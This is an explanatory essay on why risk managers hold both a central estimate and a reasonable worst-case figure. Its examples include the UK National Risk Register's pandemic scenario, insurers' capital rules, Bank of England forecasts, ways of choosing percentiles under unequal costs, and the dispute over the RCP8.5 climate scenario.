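# Planning for the worst case while telling the public the central estimate

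## Why an organisation holds two numbers for one danger

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is a public list of 95 emergencies that could seriously harm the country, from floods and power cuts to terrorist attacks. A pandemic is among the most serious. In a shorter introduction, *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the government says it plans for a disease that makes up to half the population ill. It puts the chance of such a pandemic within five years at between 5% and 25%, and adds that the share who fall ill could be higher or lower than half.

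So the government is preparing for something it does not expect. On its own figures, the odds are at least three to one against a pandemic of that kind in the next five years. Organisations that manage dangers routinely hold one number for what they think will happen and a worse one for what they must be able to cope with. When they speak in public, anyone who hears only one of the numbers can easily mistake it for the other.

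### A spread of outcomes

A careful planner thinking about next winter has in mind a range of things that might happen, some likelier than others. Statisticians call that range, together with the likelihoods, a distribution. Take an invented hospital whose managers want to know how many extra beds they will need. They imagine a hundred winters, each as likely as the next:

| Winters out of 100 | Extra beds the hospital needs |
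|---|---|
| 40 | 20 |
| 25 | 30 |
| 20 | 50 |
| 10 | 100 |
| 5 | 290 |

The most likely value, or mode, is 20 beds, because that figure occurs in more winters than any other. The median, which is the middle value when the winters are ranked by number of beds, is 30. The mean, or ordinary average, is the total number of beds for all hundred winters divided by a hundred, which is 50.

A percentile is the value below which a given share of the outcomes falls. A hundred extra beds would be enough in 95 of the hundred winters, so 100 beds is the 95th percentile. The exceedance probability is the chance that the outcome is worse than a stated level, which is 5% for 100 beds.

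These figures are so far apart because the table has a long bad tail, a few winters that are far worse than the rest. If the managers revised their estimate for the worst five winters to 690 beds each, the mean would rise from 50 to 70. The mode, the median and the 95th percentile would stay the same, because none of them depends on how bad those five winters are. A high percentile can therefore understate the worst that can happen.

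Central bankers deal with the same spread when they forecast inflation. Britton, Fisher and Whitley, in *The Inflation Report projections*, an article in the Bank of England's bulletin for February 1998, explained that when the risks lie mostly on the upside, the mean is above the median, which is above the mode. Their example came from the year before, when several building societies became banks and their customers received windfalls. The Bank thought it most likely that people would spend only a little of the money in the first year, but that if this was wrong, they would probably spend more, not less. The Bank used the mode, the most likely value, for its published "central projection".

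The choice between the mode and the mean can change the message. In August 2024 the Bank of England's most likely (modal) figures for inflation were 1.7% two years ahead and 1.5% three years ahead. Its mean figures were 2.0% and 1.8%, as MNI reported in *Skew in the forecasts the most surprising part of today's communication* (2024). The mode suggested that inflation would undershoot the Bank's 2% target, while the mean put it on target after two years, though both came from the same forecast. Wallis (2020), in *Asymmetric density forecasts of inflation and the Bank of England's fan chart*, objected to the Bank's preference for the mode because monetary stability means average inflation over a number of years, which the mode understates.

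### Forecasts and planning cases

A forecast is a statement of what somebody expects to happen, usually under stated conditions. A central estimate is the middle of what they expect. This is usually the median, but usage varies enough that the speaker has to specify which measure they mean. The Bank meant the mode. American actuaries, who estimate what insurers will have to pay out, use something close to the mean. The Actuarial Standards Board's *Property/Casualty Unpaid Claim Estimates* (2007) defines a central estimate as an expected value over the range of reasonably possible outcomes. That range may leave out extreme events if nobody can reliably estimate how much they would add.

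In the United States, the Board does not accept "best estimate" as a description of a number, because the phrase describes the quality of the work and does not specify which measure the actuary was aiming at. European Union law gives the phrase an exact meaning. The relevant article, published by the EU insurance supervisor EIOPA as *Calculation of technical provisions*, defines the best estimate as the probability-weighted average of future cash flows, discounted to today's value.

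The conditions behind a forecast matter as much as the measure it reports. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which produces the British government's official economic forecasts, describes its central forecasts as the middle of a possible range. In making them, it assumes that government policy stays as announced and that no shocks arrive. The OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) compares its March 2024 forecast that the government would borrow £87 billion in 2024–25 with the £152 billion actually borrowed. Inflation and interest rates had stayed higher than forecasters expected, and ministers had raised spending. The gap supports the OBR's view that the analysis of risks is at least as important to policymakers as the central forecast, though it doesn't make the forecast dishonest.

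A reasonable worst-case scenario is the worst plausible form of a risk once planners have set aside highly unlikely variations. In an internal method paper released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), officials are asked for a "challenging yet plausible" version of each risk. The Cabinet Office states in *About the National Risk Register* that these scenarios are not a prediction of what is most likely to happen.

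The pandemic scenario shows how far a planning case can be from a forecast. In the 2023 edition of the register, the Cabinet Office's *Pandemic* entry describes an "unmitigated" outbreak, which makes no allowance for people changing their behaviour or for government measures that slow the spread. A forecaster would need to account for these, since people do change their behaviour when a dangerous disease is going round. Planners leave them out because they are trying to find out how large a response the country needs, so they can't start by assuming that the response works.

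The scenario provides planning assumptions, which are figures for what planners should be able to cope with. Half the UK population is 33.5 million people, according to the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) in its *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026). If that many people fall ill and 4% of them need hospital care, there would be 1.34 million patients. UKHSA adds that a quarter of those patients, or about 335,000 people, would need the highest level of critical care. If 2.5% of the sick die, there would be close to 840,000 deaths. A hospital manager can use these figures without believing that any of this will happen. Government departments and local resilience forums, which bring together emergency services, councils and health bodies, use the scenarios to write response plans and build up the means to carry them out, according to the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*.

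(UKHSA also uses the word "assumptions" for the judgements that go into a scenario, such as how a virus might behave. A planning assumption is a figure that comes out of one.)

Planning cases for similar dangers can differ a great deal, depending on what planners assume. UKHSA's reasonable worst case for a new coronavirus is 10 million confirmed infections and 100,000 deaths in the first year. That death toll is a fraction of the Cabinet Office's. The two cases cover different diseases and time spans, but they also treat the response differently. UKHSA assumes that a vaccine begins to reach people after about three months, and that testing and other measures help to slow the spread. To interpret either death toll, readers need to know whether it allows for a response.

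### What to expect and what to survive

Insurers are a clear example of organisations that honestly hold two numbers, because European law requires them to calculate both a best estimate and a capital requirement. The best estimate uses realistic assumptions and covers the claims an insurer expects to pay. The capital requirement is based on the losses it must be able to survive. Under EIOPA's *Calculation of the Solvency Capital Requirement*, an insurer must hold enough capital to absorb its losses over one year with 99.5% confidence, which leaves a one-in-200 chance of a worse loss. For existing business, this capital covers only unexpected losses. Calculating the capital requirement doesn't lead people to think the insurer is lying about its best estimate.

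The Actuarial Standards Board says an actuary should not bias an estimate upwards or downwards relative to the measure it is meant to capture. By this standard, an estimate above the expected value is not biased if the actuary set out to produce a high one. It would be wrong only as an estimate of the expected value, which the actuary was not asked for.

The pandemic figures are a starker example. Suppose, for illustration, that the Cabinet Office's pandemic, which would kill 840,000 people, has a one in ten chance of happening within five years, and that the only alternative is no pandemic. The most likely number of deaths and the median are then both zero. The mean is 84,000, which would not be the toll in either case. The planning figure is still 840,000. A minister could consistently tell the public "we do not expect this" and then order protective equipment for it.

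An organisation will find it hard to do without a central estimate, even if it publishes only scenarios. In April 2026, with conflict in the Middle East pushing up energy prices, the Bank of England published three scenarios and no central forecast. Bank staff put the most severe scenario at roughly the 95th percentile of energy prices implied by options markets. In the speech *Central reservations*, Taylor (2026), a member of the Bank's interest-rate committee, argued that a central forecast exists even when it is unpublished, because each scenario is a departure from it. Taylor also warned that if a central bank does not give a central view, others will supply one, and cited the economist Charles Goodhart's remark that people shown an odd number of scenarios tend to assume the middle one is central. The argument also applies to other dangers, because it is hard to judge how severe a planning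 case is without knowing what the planners actually expect.

Engineers work with two numbers when they size a dam's spillway for a flood it will probably never carry. AI developers do something similar when they prepare for misuse, or for dangerous abilities their tests cannot rule out, while telling customers what they expect a product to do.

### When the gap is dishonest

An organisation can honestly plan for one number and give the public another, however far apart they are, if it believes the first is a sound worst case and the second a sound central estimate. Giving the public a figure it does not believe would be dishonest.

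The invented hospital can truthfully announce that the most likely need is 20 extra beds. If its managers announce that they expect to need no more than 20, they are misleading people, because their own table shows that 60 winters in 100 would need more. This is over-reassurance, which means publicly making a danger sound smaller or less uncertain than the speaker believes it to be. Managers who want a bigger budget could mislead in the opposite direction by presenting the 290-bed winter as the one that is coming.

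A speaker who picks a true number because it is the most comfortable one falls somewhere between honest and dishonest. If a spokesperson gives the mode for a danger with a long bad tail, without saying that it is the mode, the statement is not false, but listeners may come away believing something that the spokesperson does not. The Actuarial Standards Board's rule, which is to name the measure and consider whether it suits the purpose, is a decent remedy. It will rightly be uncomfortable for an organisation that uses the mean in good years and the mode in bad ones.

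Many misleading statements are merely careless. DHSC, the British health department, writes in its pandemic strategy that the worst-case scenario "projects" half the population falling ill. The Cabinet Office used the verb "assumes", whereas "projects" makes the scenario sound like something the government expects. In the guide to the 2026 register, the government writes of infection in "up to" half the population, which makes the figure sound like a maximum, but says elsewhere that the share could be higher. The Bank of England had a similar problem with its early inflation charts, which showed a shaded band around the central line. Britton and colleagues recalled that readers often took the edges of the band for upper and lower limits, although the Bank would normally have expected inflation to stay inside it only a little over half the time.

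### Two opposite complaints

Organisations that use two numbers draw criticism from both sides, including the complaint that they hide the danger. The public register is a version of a classified assessment, but from 2008, when it first appeared, until the 2023 edition, it did not match that assessment in structure and content. Readers could not tell how closely the public account followed the private one. In 2023 the Cabinet Office released more than ever before and said it was withholding only a small number of highly sensitive details. People who live with a danger have a fair claim to know what their government is preparing for. If they find out only afterwards, a calm public message can look like a lie, even if the officials who wrote it believed it.

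News coverage often causes the alarm behind the other complaint, that officials frighten people with an unlikely case. The Cabinet Office had given a likelihood of 5–25% and a toll of "up to" 840,000 deaths. The headline of GB News' *UK warns '25 per cent' chance of 'catastrophic' pandemic* turned this into a 25% chance of a pandemic that would kill nearly a million people. The journalists had used the top of the probability range and rounded up the upper figure for deaths. They also reported that a Cabinet Office official stressed this was only a worst-case scenario and took no account of a possible vaccine, but anyone who read only the headline would have missed that.

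Publishing the planning case answers complaints about secrecy but makes it easier to accuse the organisation of scaremongering. The Cabinet Office tried to manage this by aiming the 2023 register at professionals and informing the general public through separate campaigns on particular dangers, such as severe weather and online crime. But the register was still on a public website, where journalists could read it.

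## Choosing how severe a case to prepare for

The right level of preparation depends on how much harm a shortage does compared with a surplus. An organisation that prepares for the median will have too little about half the time, but preparing for the worst thing anyone can imagine will leave it little money for anything else.

Most people already allow for more than the average delay when they have a plane to catch. Finkel (1994), in *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults*, imagines a traveller who hears that the line at the ticket counter could take 20 minutes or no time at all. She is unlikely to allow only ten minutes, because being a minute late is far worse for her than being a minute early.

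### The rule for unequal costs

Suppose each bed a hospital is short costs u and each spare bed costs o. The hospital can find the right number by adding beds one at a time and checking whether the next one is worth having.

The next bed will stand empty if demand turns out no higher than the number of beds the hospital already has. This happens with probability F, so on average the next bed wastes F × o. If demand turns out higher, which happens with probability 1 − F, the bed reduces the shortage by one, so on average it saves (1 − F) × u.

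The bed is worth adding as long as the saving is bigger than the waste. For the first few beds it will be, because almost any winter would fill them. As the hospital adds more, F rises, so the expected waste grows and the expected saving shrinks, until the two are equal:

(1 − F) × u = F × o

Rearranging gives F = u / (u + o). F is the share of outcomes that the hospital's beds would cover, so the hospital should prepare up to the percentile u / (u + o). If a missing bed is as bad as a spare one, this is the median. If it is nine times as bad, u / (u + o) is 9/10, or the 90th percentile.

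In an invented region, the median demand for beds is 1,000 and demand is lognormal, meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve, so demand is as likely to be more than double the median as less than half of it. The standard deviation of the logarithm is 0.8, which puts about two-thirds of outcomes between 450 and 2,230 beds. The long upper tail raises the mean to about 1,377 beds.

| Cost of a missing bed compared with a spare one | Percentile to prepare for | Beds |
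|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50th | 1,000 |
| 3 times | 75th | 1,720 |
| 9 times | 90th | 2,790 |
| 99 times | 99th | 6,430 |

Preparing for the mean, 1,377 beds, would be right only if being one bed short were about 1.9 times as bad as having one bed too many.

Too much caution can be as harmful as too little. Suppose a missing bed is in fact nine times as bad as a spare one, and losses are measured in spare beds. A region that prepares for the median then loses about 5,480 on average, mostly through shortages. Preparing for the 90th percentile reduces the average loss to about 2,960, but preparing for the 99th raises it to about 5,280, almost all from unused beds.

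Every plan implies a ratio, though planners may be reluctant to name it because doing so seems to put a price on patients. A manager who settles on 2,790 beds has implicitly treated a missing bed as nine times worse than an empty one. The one-in-200 rule for European insurers corresponds to a ratio of 199 to one.

The ratio also depends on whether the planner counts only the hospital's losses, such as a fine for a shortage, or also the deaths of patients. The simple rule assumes that the thousandth missing bed does no more harm than the first. If a large shortage would make the whole hospital break down, the region should prepare for more than the rule implies. If the region could open extra wards within days, it can hold fewer beds in advance.

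The tail of the distribution is often the hardest part to estimate. If the standard deviation of the logarithm were 1.0 instead of 0.8, the 90th percentile would rise from 2,790 beds to about 3,600, but the 99th would rise from 6,430 to about 10,240. An organisation that is more worried about a shortage will plan for a higher percentile, so its plan will depend more on the outcomes for which it has the least data.

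### When nobody can defend a probability

Some dangers, such as nuclear war, have too few past cases for planners to estimate their probability by counting. The US National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) describes a method for such cases. Analysts break a scenario into steps and estimate the chance of each step given the ones before it, using expert opinion, models and data from similar situations.

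Even a rough probability may be enough. In the bed example, the last bed is worth having if the chance of needing it is above o / (u + o), which is 10% at nine to one and 1% at 99 to one. Experts who cannot settle whether the chance is 3% or 4% may still agree that it is above 1%, which is enough to justify the bed at 99 to one.

If they can't agree even on that, planners can use a rule that needs no probabilities, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951. Regret, in Savage's sense, is the gap between what a choice ends up costing and what the best choice would have cost with hindsight. Minimax regret means choosing the plan whose largest possible regret is smallest. Suppose planners know only that demand will be somewhere between 500 and 6,000 beds, and that a missing bed costs nine times a spare one:

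| Beds prepared | Regret if demand is 500 | Regret if demand is 6,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 49,500 |
| 3,000 | 2,500 | 27,000 |
| 5,450 | 4,950 | 4,950 |
| 6,000 | 5,500 | 0 |

The rule selects 5,450, where the two regrets are equal. In general it picks the point u / (u + o) of the way from the bottom of the range to the top, which here is nine-tenths. The percentile rule uses the same fraction, but here the fraction measures distance along the range, regardless of how likely any part of the range is.

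This makes the answer very sensitive to the top of the range. If someone says demand could reach 20,000, the plan rises from 5,450 beds to 18,050. Each extra bed in the worst case adds nine-tenths of a bed to the plan, however far-fetched that case is. Minimax regret is therefore reliable only if planners have a good process for deciding which scenarios belong in the range.

An old objection to planning for the worst is that anyone can attach a terrible scenario to any action. Paying for spare beds might take money from a cancer service whose patients then die. A vaccine might have a side effect that nobody has found. If one such scenario were enough to reject an action, planners would have to reject every action, including doing nothing.

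Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, makes this objection in *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007). The book discusses the view, associated with US Vice-President Dick Cheney, that the government should treat a 1% chance of a catastrophic attack as a certainty. Sunstein replies that the response carries its own risks, some of which might also reach 1%. He still defends precaution against catastrophic and irreversible harm. Where officials can't assign probabilities, they may be right to avoid the worst outcome, provided that it is much worse than the worst outcomes of the alternatives and that the burden of avoiding it isn't too great. This rule answers the objection fairly well, because it makes planners consider the worst case for each option. But they also need some sense of which worst cases are plausible, because otherwise they can imagine a disaster for any option.

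The sociologist Lee Clarke is more favorable to planning for worst cases. *Worst Cases* (2006) argues that officials and experts rely too heavily on probability and so neglect disasters they consider unlikely. Clarke wants them to add "possibilistic" thinking, which means starting from what could happen and working out the consequences. The objection is stronger against this approach, because there is no end to what could happen, and a hospital can't use it to decide how many beds to buy. The approach is more useful for finding weak points. Managers who ask what would happen if the basement flooded during a power cut may discover that the emergency generator is in the basement, and they don't need to know how likely a flood is to see that moving it is cheap.

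The National Academies' nuclear committee similarly warns in its report that officials who rely on a worst-case or most-likely scenario limit their options, and that a wider set of scenarios gives them a better chance of spotting rare disasters in advance. But to size a stockpile, someone has to decide which scenarios are too implausible to plan for. The British government uses the word "reasonable" in "reasonable worst-case scenario" to exclude them.

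### How caution accumulates

A plan can end up far more cautious than anyone intended when planners multiply several cautious estimates together. The number of beds a region needs depends on how many people fall ill, what share of them need a bed and how long each patient stays. Suppose a different team estimates each factor and, to be safe, reports its 95th percentile. The planner multiplies the three figures and tells the board that the result is a 95th-percentile estimate.

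If the three factors are independent, lognormal and equally uncertain, multiplying their 95th-percentile values gives about the 99.8th percentile of demand, not the 95th, because all three are rarely bad together. The logarithms of the factors add up, and the standard deviation of their sum is only about 1.73 times that of one, because independent errors partly cancel. The teams' safety margins add up in full, to three times the margin for one. Each team went 1.645 standard deviations above its median, so the product is 2.85 standard deviations above the overall median, a level that demand has about a 1 in 450 chance of exceeding.

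In the bed example, the true 95th percentile is about 3,730 beds. If three teams each reported a 95th percentile, the region would plan for about 9,770. That number is right only if a missing bed is about 450 times as bad as a spare one, and nobody in the process chose or saw that ratio.

The error is smaller when the factors move together. If a virus that infects more people also keeps them in hospital longer, the three bad outcomes are more likely to coincide. If the factors always rise and fall together, the product is the 95th percentile. Planners therefore need to know how the factors are related. The usual remedy is for each team to report its whole distribution. The planner then combines the distributions, normally by simulating many thousands of winters, and chooses a single percentile at the end.

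Written scenarios can go wrong in a similar way. The National Academies report notes that each detail analysts add to a scenario makes it less likely. A severe pandemic is more likely than a severe pandemic that begins in January during a nurses' strike, though the longer version may well sound more realistic.

### The dispute over cautious assumptions

American regulators have argued for decades about how severe a case to prepare for, mostly over chemicals that might cause cancer. *The Peril and Promise of Risk Assessment*, written in 1991 by Belzer, a White House budget office economist, described how caution entered risk assessments at one step after another. Laboratories used sensitive strains of rats and mice and gave them the highest dose they could tolerate. Analysts often took the result from whichever species, strain and sex had responded most strongly. They converted the dose to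 human terms with a formula that gave risks seven to twelve times higher than the main alternative, and they assumed that people were exposed continuously for 70 years. Belzer concluded that the final risk estimates often exceeded the risk to the average exposed person by orders of magnitude.

The choice of mathematical model could matter just as much. When the US workplace safety regulator estimated the cancer risk from cadmium, it tried five models. Near the proposed exposure limit, two gave a lifetime risk of around one in 1,000 and two gave a risk of practically zero. Belzer objected that none of the five had a better biological basis than the others, so choosing between them was a policy decision that looked like science.

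The economists Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser had made the best-known case against this practice in *The Perils of Prudence* (1988). They argued that cautious estimates distort regulation and can leave the public less safe. Upper estimates exceed expected values most for the dangers that scientists understand least, so a regulator who ranks dangers by their upper estimates will put obscure ones ahead of familiar ones. For example, a regulator might be able to ban only one of two chemicals. The first kills an expected ten people a year and at most 12. The second kills an expected two but possibly 40. If the regulator goes by the worst case, it will ban the second, and the expected number of deaths will be eight a year higher than if it had banned the first.

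In 1994 a US National Research Council committee advising the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) on toxic air pollutants could not agree on how cautious the agency's assumptions should be, and printed both sides as appendices to its report. Finkel, a committee member, wrote the defence of caution, proposing that the EPA fill gaps in the science with the most cautious assumption that knowledgeable scientists consider plausible. Under this proposal, the EPA would abandon that assumption only when persuasive evidence, reflected in a general consensus of scientists, supported a change.

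Finkel points out that each kind of central estimate treats errors differently. Choosing one therefore involves a value judgement, although critics of caution tend to speak of "best estimates" as if it did not. The mode has the best chance of being exactly right but ignores the size of any error. The median makes overestimates and underestimates equally likely, whatever their size. The mean takes size into account but gives overestimates and underestimates equal weight. A cautious estimate gives underestimates more weight. In the bed example, an agency that plans for the median has decided that a missing bed matters no more than a spare one, and it should explain why.

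Finkel also distinguishes prudence from misestimation. An agency that aims for the 95th percentile and hits it is being prudent, and people who object have different values, but landing on the 99.9th instead is a mistake whatever the agency's values. Finkel faulted the EPA for implying that its estimates were 95th-percentile upper bounds when they combined several 95th-percentile figures.

Finkel's reply is weaker on accumulated caution itself. He argues that when a quantity is extremely uncertain, its long tail can pull the mean up as high as the 95th percentile. Multiplying several 95th percentiles together gives a figure no higher than the mean of the product, which is hardly excessive. The arithmetic is right, but it requires each quantity to be uncertain by a factor of about 25 in either direction. That may be true of some cancer risks. In the bed example, each quantity is uncertain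 by a factor of about 1.6, and the planner's 9,770 beds are seven times the mean.

The opposing appendix, the National Academies' *Making Full Use of Scientific Information in Risk Assessment*, accepted cautious assumptions as a starting point but objected to making them so hard to replace, arguing that this would discourage research. It gave the example of formaldehyde, for which the EPA's cautious starting assumption produced an upper estimate of 1.6% for the cancer risk at one part per million in air. Measurements of how much of the chemical reached the tissue of rats, and later of monkeys, lowered the upper estimate roughly fiftyfold, to about 0.03%.

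Finkel's opponents also wanted the officials making the decision, rather than the scientists, to choose how cautious to be. They used the airport example against him, arguing that the traveller would rather know the odds of a delay than get a single cautious travel time. She would want to hear that the drive normally takes 30 minutes, with a 20% chance of a 10 to 30 minute delay and a less than 5% chance of taking over an hour. If scientists supply only one number, whoever picks the assumptions behind it has in effect set the policy.

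The two sides were closer on this point than they sounded, because Finkel also wanted scientists to report distributions. The cost rule suggests a division of labour that both could accept. Scientists describe the range of outcomes without leaning either way, and the people accountable for the decision supply the costs that determine which percentile to prepare for. The two sides still disagreed about cases where one theory predicts serious harm and another predicts none. The whole committee agreed that reporting only the average of the two would be wrong, since neither theory predicts it.

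American courts are still deciding how much caution the EPA may build into its assumptions. On 15 September 2026, a federal appeals court threw out the agency's 2024 restrictions on methylene chloride, a widely used solvent. According to the National Law Review's *Fifth Circuit Vacates EPA's Methylene-Chloride Risk-Management Rule Under TSCA*, one of the court's reasons was that the agency had assumed workers wear no protective equipment, even where its use is common. Like the Cabinet Office's "unmitigated" pandemic scenario, this assumption leaves out precautions that people normally take.

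### A climate scenario that people took for a forecast

RCP8.5 is a scenario in which greenhouse gas emissions rise throughout the century, with heavy coal use and little effective climate policy, and global temperature ends up at least 4°C above pre-industrial levels. Climate modellers designed it as the high end of a set of scenarios, and it is useful for studying how the climate responds to very high emissions. But many researchers and journalists called it "business as usual", which made it sound like the expected future. The climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters asked their colleagues to stop doing this in *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (2020).

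The gap between RCP8.5 and the expected path is now wide. A United Nations report projects about 2.8°C of warming this century under current policies, according to Scripps News' *UN report calls out US emissions* (2026). In 2026 climate modellers dropped emissions as high as RCP8.5's from the scenarios for their next round of work. Pielke (2026), in *The Retreat Continues*, puts total carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels up to 2100 at 7,380 billion tonnes in the newer version of RCP8.5 and 3,438 billion in the highest of the new scenarios. Pielke, a long-standing critic of RCP8.5, also quotes the modellers' warning that their new medium scenario is not a "most likely" one.

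In May 2026 President Donald Trump declared that the UN's top climate committee had admitted its projections were wrong. This was false, as McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather explained in *Factcheck* (2026). The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the body Trump apparently meant, doesn't develop or own the scenarios and had published no such statement. But the claim was easy to believe because people had for years presented RCP8.5 as the expected future. A scenario can become implausible without anybody having been wrong, provided nobody presented it as a forecast.

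Planners who drop the scenario still have to choose how severe a climate to prepare for. Both emissions and the strength of the climate's response are uncertain. A city sizing a sea wall needs a high percentile of sea level, which could result from moderate emissions and a strong response. If its engineers combine the highest emissions with the strongest response, they stack caution as the three hospital teams did. They can't work out which percentile they have reached, because RCP8.5 comes without a probability.

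### The 2025 executive order

*Restoring Gold Standard Science*, an executive order that Trump signed on 23 May 2025, addressed this dispute in instructions to US government agencies. It cites RCP8.5 as a worst-case scenario that agencies had used misleadingly, and says that the scenario assumes more coal use than the world's recoverable reserves would allow. Its other example is a fisheries agency that based restrictions on a worst-case projection for the North Atlantic right whale. The agency thought the projection was "very likely" wrong, and an appeals court overturned the agency opinion behind the restrictions.

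The order requires federal employees to be open about how likely their assumptions and scenarios are. It says they should rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary" ones only where the law requires it or where these are "otherwise pertinent to the agency's action". The head of each agency decides how far the order applies to military, foreign and security matters.

The demand for openness is good, and it would have prevented much of the confusion over RCP8.5. The restriction is harder to apply because the order doesn't define "highly unlikely" or account for the harm a shortage would do. Most people would call a 1% chance highly unlikely, yet at a ratio of 99 to one it is the right level to use in planning the region's beds. The exception for "pertinent" scenarios could allow such a plan, so the order's effect depends on how officials interpret it.

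They have since read the order broadly. On 25 August 2026, the US Global Change Research Program proposed amending its 2023 National Climate Assessment, an official study of climate risks (Pacenza, Stoll and Chernila, *Trump Administration Moves to Amend National Climate Study*, 2026). Under the amendment, RCP8.5 and similar scenarios "should not be used in authoritative federal work products" (Los Angeles Times, *The Trump administration wants to revise the latest National Climate Assessment*, 2026). This ban goes further than the order, which allows unlikely scenarios where they are relevant.

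In *Comment on proposed amendment to the Fifth National Climate Assessment* (2026), Kopp, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, agrees that very high emissions are not the expected or central case, but wants the government to withdraw the amendment and leave the question to the next assessment, with proper peer review. California's attorney general, one of several who opposed the amendment, objected that it would stop agencies from planning for serious harm.

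The executive order was still in force in September 2026, when the administration was citing it as the reason for the amendment, and there is no sign that Trump has revoked it since. The Los Angeles Times reported on 10 September that about 100 public comments had arrived and that it was unclear when a decision would be made.

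## Writing a reasonable worst-case scenario and finding its faults

RCP8.5 was published without a probability, which made it easy to assume it was the likely outcome. The UK government gives each scenario in its risk register a likelihood as well as a severity. The scenarios come from the National Security Risk Assessment, the classified study behind the public register. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023) is the fullest public account of how officials write and score them.

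### Getting a danger onto the list

Every risk has an owner, usually the department that would lead the response. DHSC, the health department, owns the pandemic risk. Departments propose risks after consulting experts inside and outside government. To be included, a risk must be likely enough and capable of substantial harm at a national level. An older method paper, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry released, sets the minimum likelihood at 1 in 100,000. The paper converts this to a percentage incorrectly; the correct figure is 0.001%.

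This minimum excludes very little. The lowest likelihood band in the 2026 register covers everything below 0.2% (1 in 500), and a risk 200 times less likely than that could still qualify.

It matters more whether officials think of a danger as sudden or gradual. Since 2023 the register has covered only "acute" risks, distinct events that may need an emergency response. The government assesses "chronic" risks, such as climate change, separately. In February 2026 the government was asked in Parliament whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. Jarvis (2026), a minister, replied in the written answer *Artificial Intelligence* that the government kept the register's scenarios under review and that the 2025 edition referred to AI as a chronic risk. The guide to the July 2026 edition still describes AI's evolving impact as chronic. Anyone who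 expects a loss of control to happen suddenly would dispute that classification, because it keeps the risk off the register's matrix of likelihood and harm.

Officials can also miss an acute risk. In April 2010 ash from an Icelandic volcano closed much of Europe's airspace for about six days. The UK's assessment had no volcanic scenario until the government added one after the eruption. The Cabinet Office aims for a varied set of scenarios, not a complete list of dangers, so that plans for the scenarios' common consequences, such as mass casualties or a loss of power, will also help in an emergency that nobody listed.

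### Writing the scenario

The owner then writes a scenario, drawing on data, models and past events. In 2015 the Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies* described this scenario as a "challenging manifestation" of the risk, after officials had excluded highly implausible versions. The UK government's 2026 guide excludes "highly unlikely extremes". Neither document specifies how unlikely a scenario must be to be excluded, so two departments could follow the same instruction and write scenarios of very different severity.

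The pandemic entry shows what a usable scenario contains. A later internal assessment, also released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), describes a new disease that spreads quickly because people have no immunity to it. The scenario combines a high attack rate (the share of the population who fall ill) with the hospital and death rates that produce the planning assumptions. It leaves open how the disease spreads and whether it comes in one wave or several.

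In the 2023 public version, the Cabinet Office added that the emergency stage would last at least nine months. Planners need the duration as much as the total number of patients. If 1.34 million people need hospital care over nine months, hospitals admit about 4,900 a day on average. Over two years, the same total is about 1,800 a day. If each patient stays ten days, patients fill about 49,000 beds at a time over nine months, or 18,000 over two years. A single sharp wave would fill many more at its peak, so planners can't work out how many beds hospitals need if the scenario doesn't specify the number of waves.

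### Scoring likelihood

The owner next estimates the chance that the scenario will happen at least once within a set period, and converts it to a score. The 2026 guide gives these bands:

| Score | Chance of the scenario |
|---|---|
| 5 | More than 25% |
| 4 | 5–25% |
| 3 | 1–5% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% |
| 1 | Less than 0.2% |

Each boundary is five times the one below it. A pandemic scores 4, which the guide calls "high". The register labels the same band "highly unlikely", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*. Both labels are defensible, since a 15% chance is high for a catastrophe but still means it probably won't happen. But owners are supposed to leave "highly unlikely" extremes out of their scenarios, and an owner who took the phrase in the register's sense could exclude anything with less than a one in four chance.

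The period is five years for accidents and natural hazards but two for malicious acts, because those threats change faster. Officials estimate the chance of an attack by weighing how much attackers want to carry it out against how capable they are and how vulnerable their targets are.

One such attack is new in the 2026 register. As Infosecurity Magazine describes the scenario, a sophisticated attacker breaks into one or more colocation data centres, where many companies keep their servers, and can steal customer data and business secrets. Getting systems running again takes days or weeks, and restoring the information could take years. The register puts the likelihood at 5–25%, like that of a pandemic.

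The two are not equally likely, however, because their chances are assessed over different periods, which their positions on the matrix don't show. Suppose the pandemic has a 20% chance over five years and the cyber attack a 20% chance over two, and the danger is constant over time. The pandemic then has a chance of about 4% in any one year, and the cyber attack about 11%. Over five years, the chance of the cyber attack would be 43%.

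Comparing editions can mislead in the same way. The 2015 register covered the next five years. The 2019 assessment covered only two, according to the Royal Academy of Engineering's *National Security Risk Assessment Methodology Review*, and in 2023 the Cabinet Office went back to five for non-malicious risks. A danger with an 8.5% chance over two years has a 20% chance over five, so its figure would have more than doubled even if the danger had not changed.

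### Scoring harm

Owners score harm from 0 to 5 on each of seven dimensions: human welfare, public behaviour, essential services, the economy, the environment, security and international relations. Officials then combine these into one overall score. According to the older method paper, the criteria broadly match the planning assumptions, so a department that estimates deaths for the score also gives mortuary planners a figure they can use.

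The scale for harm, like the one for likelihood, rises in multiples. In the 2023 register, a score of 3 for deaths meant 41 to 200, and a score of 5 meant more than 1,000. These bands help to explain the figures for the data-centre attack, which the 2026 register rates as "moderate", or 3, with up to 200 deaths, up to 400 casualties and costs in the hundreds of millions of pounds. The figure of 200 deaths is the top of a band rather than an estimate of how many people this attack would kill.

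At the other end of the scale, the top score has no upper limit. The pandemic scenario, with 840,000 deaths, has the same overall score as a failure of the water supply, and both are in the same square of the 2026 matrix. Someone deciding how to divide money between them would need the underlying figures.

The score for the data-centre attack may also be an average. In 2023 the Cabinet Office grouped some of its most sensitive risks by theme and plotted each group at its average score. Infosecurity Magazine reports identical scores for new cyber attacks on data infrastructure, water and policing, and the 2026 matrix shows cyber attacks under a single number. If the Cabinet Office averaged these risks, the published score may not match any of them. For example, two attacks that score 5 and 1 for harm would both appear as a 3.

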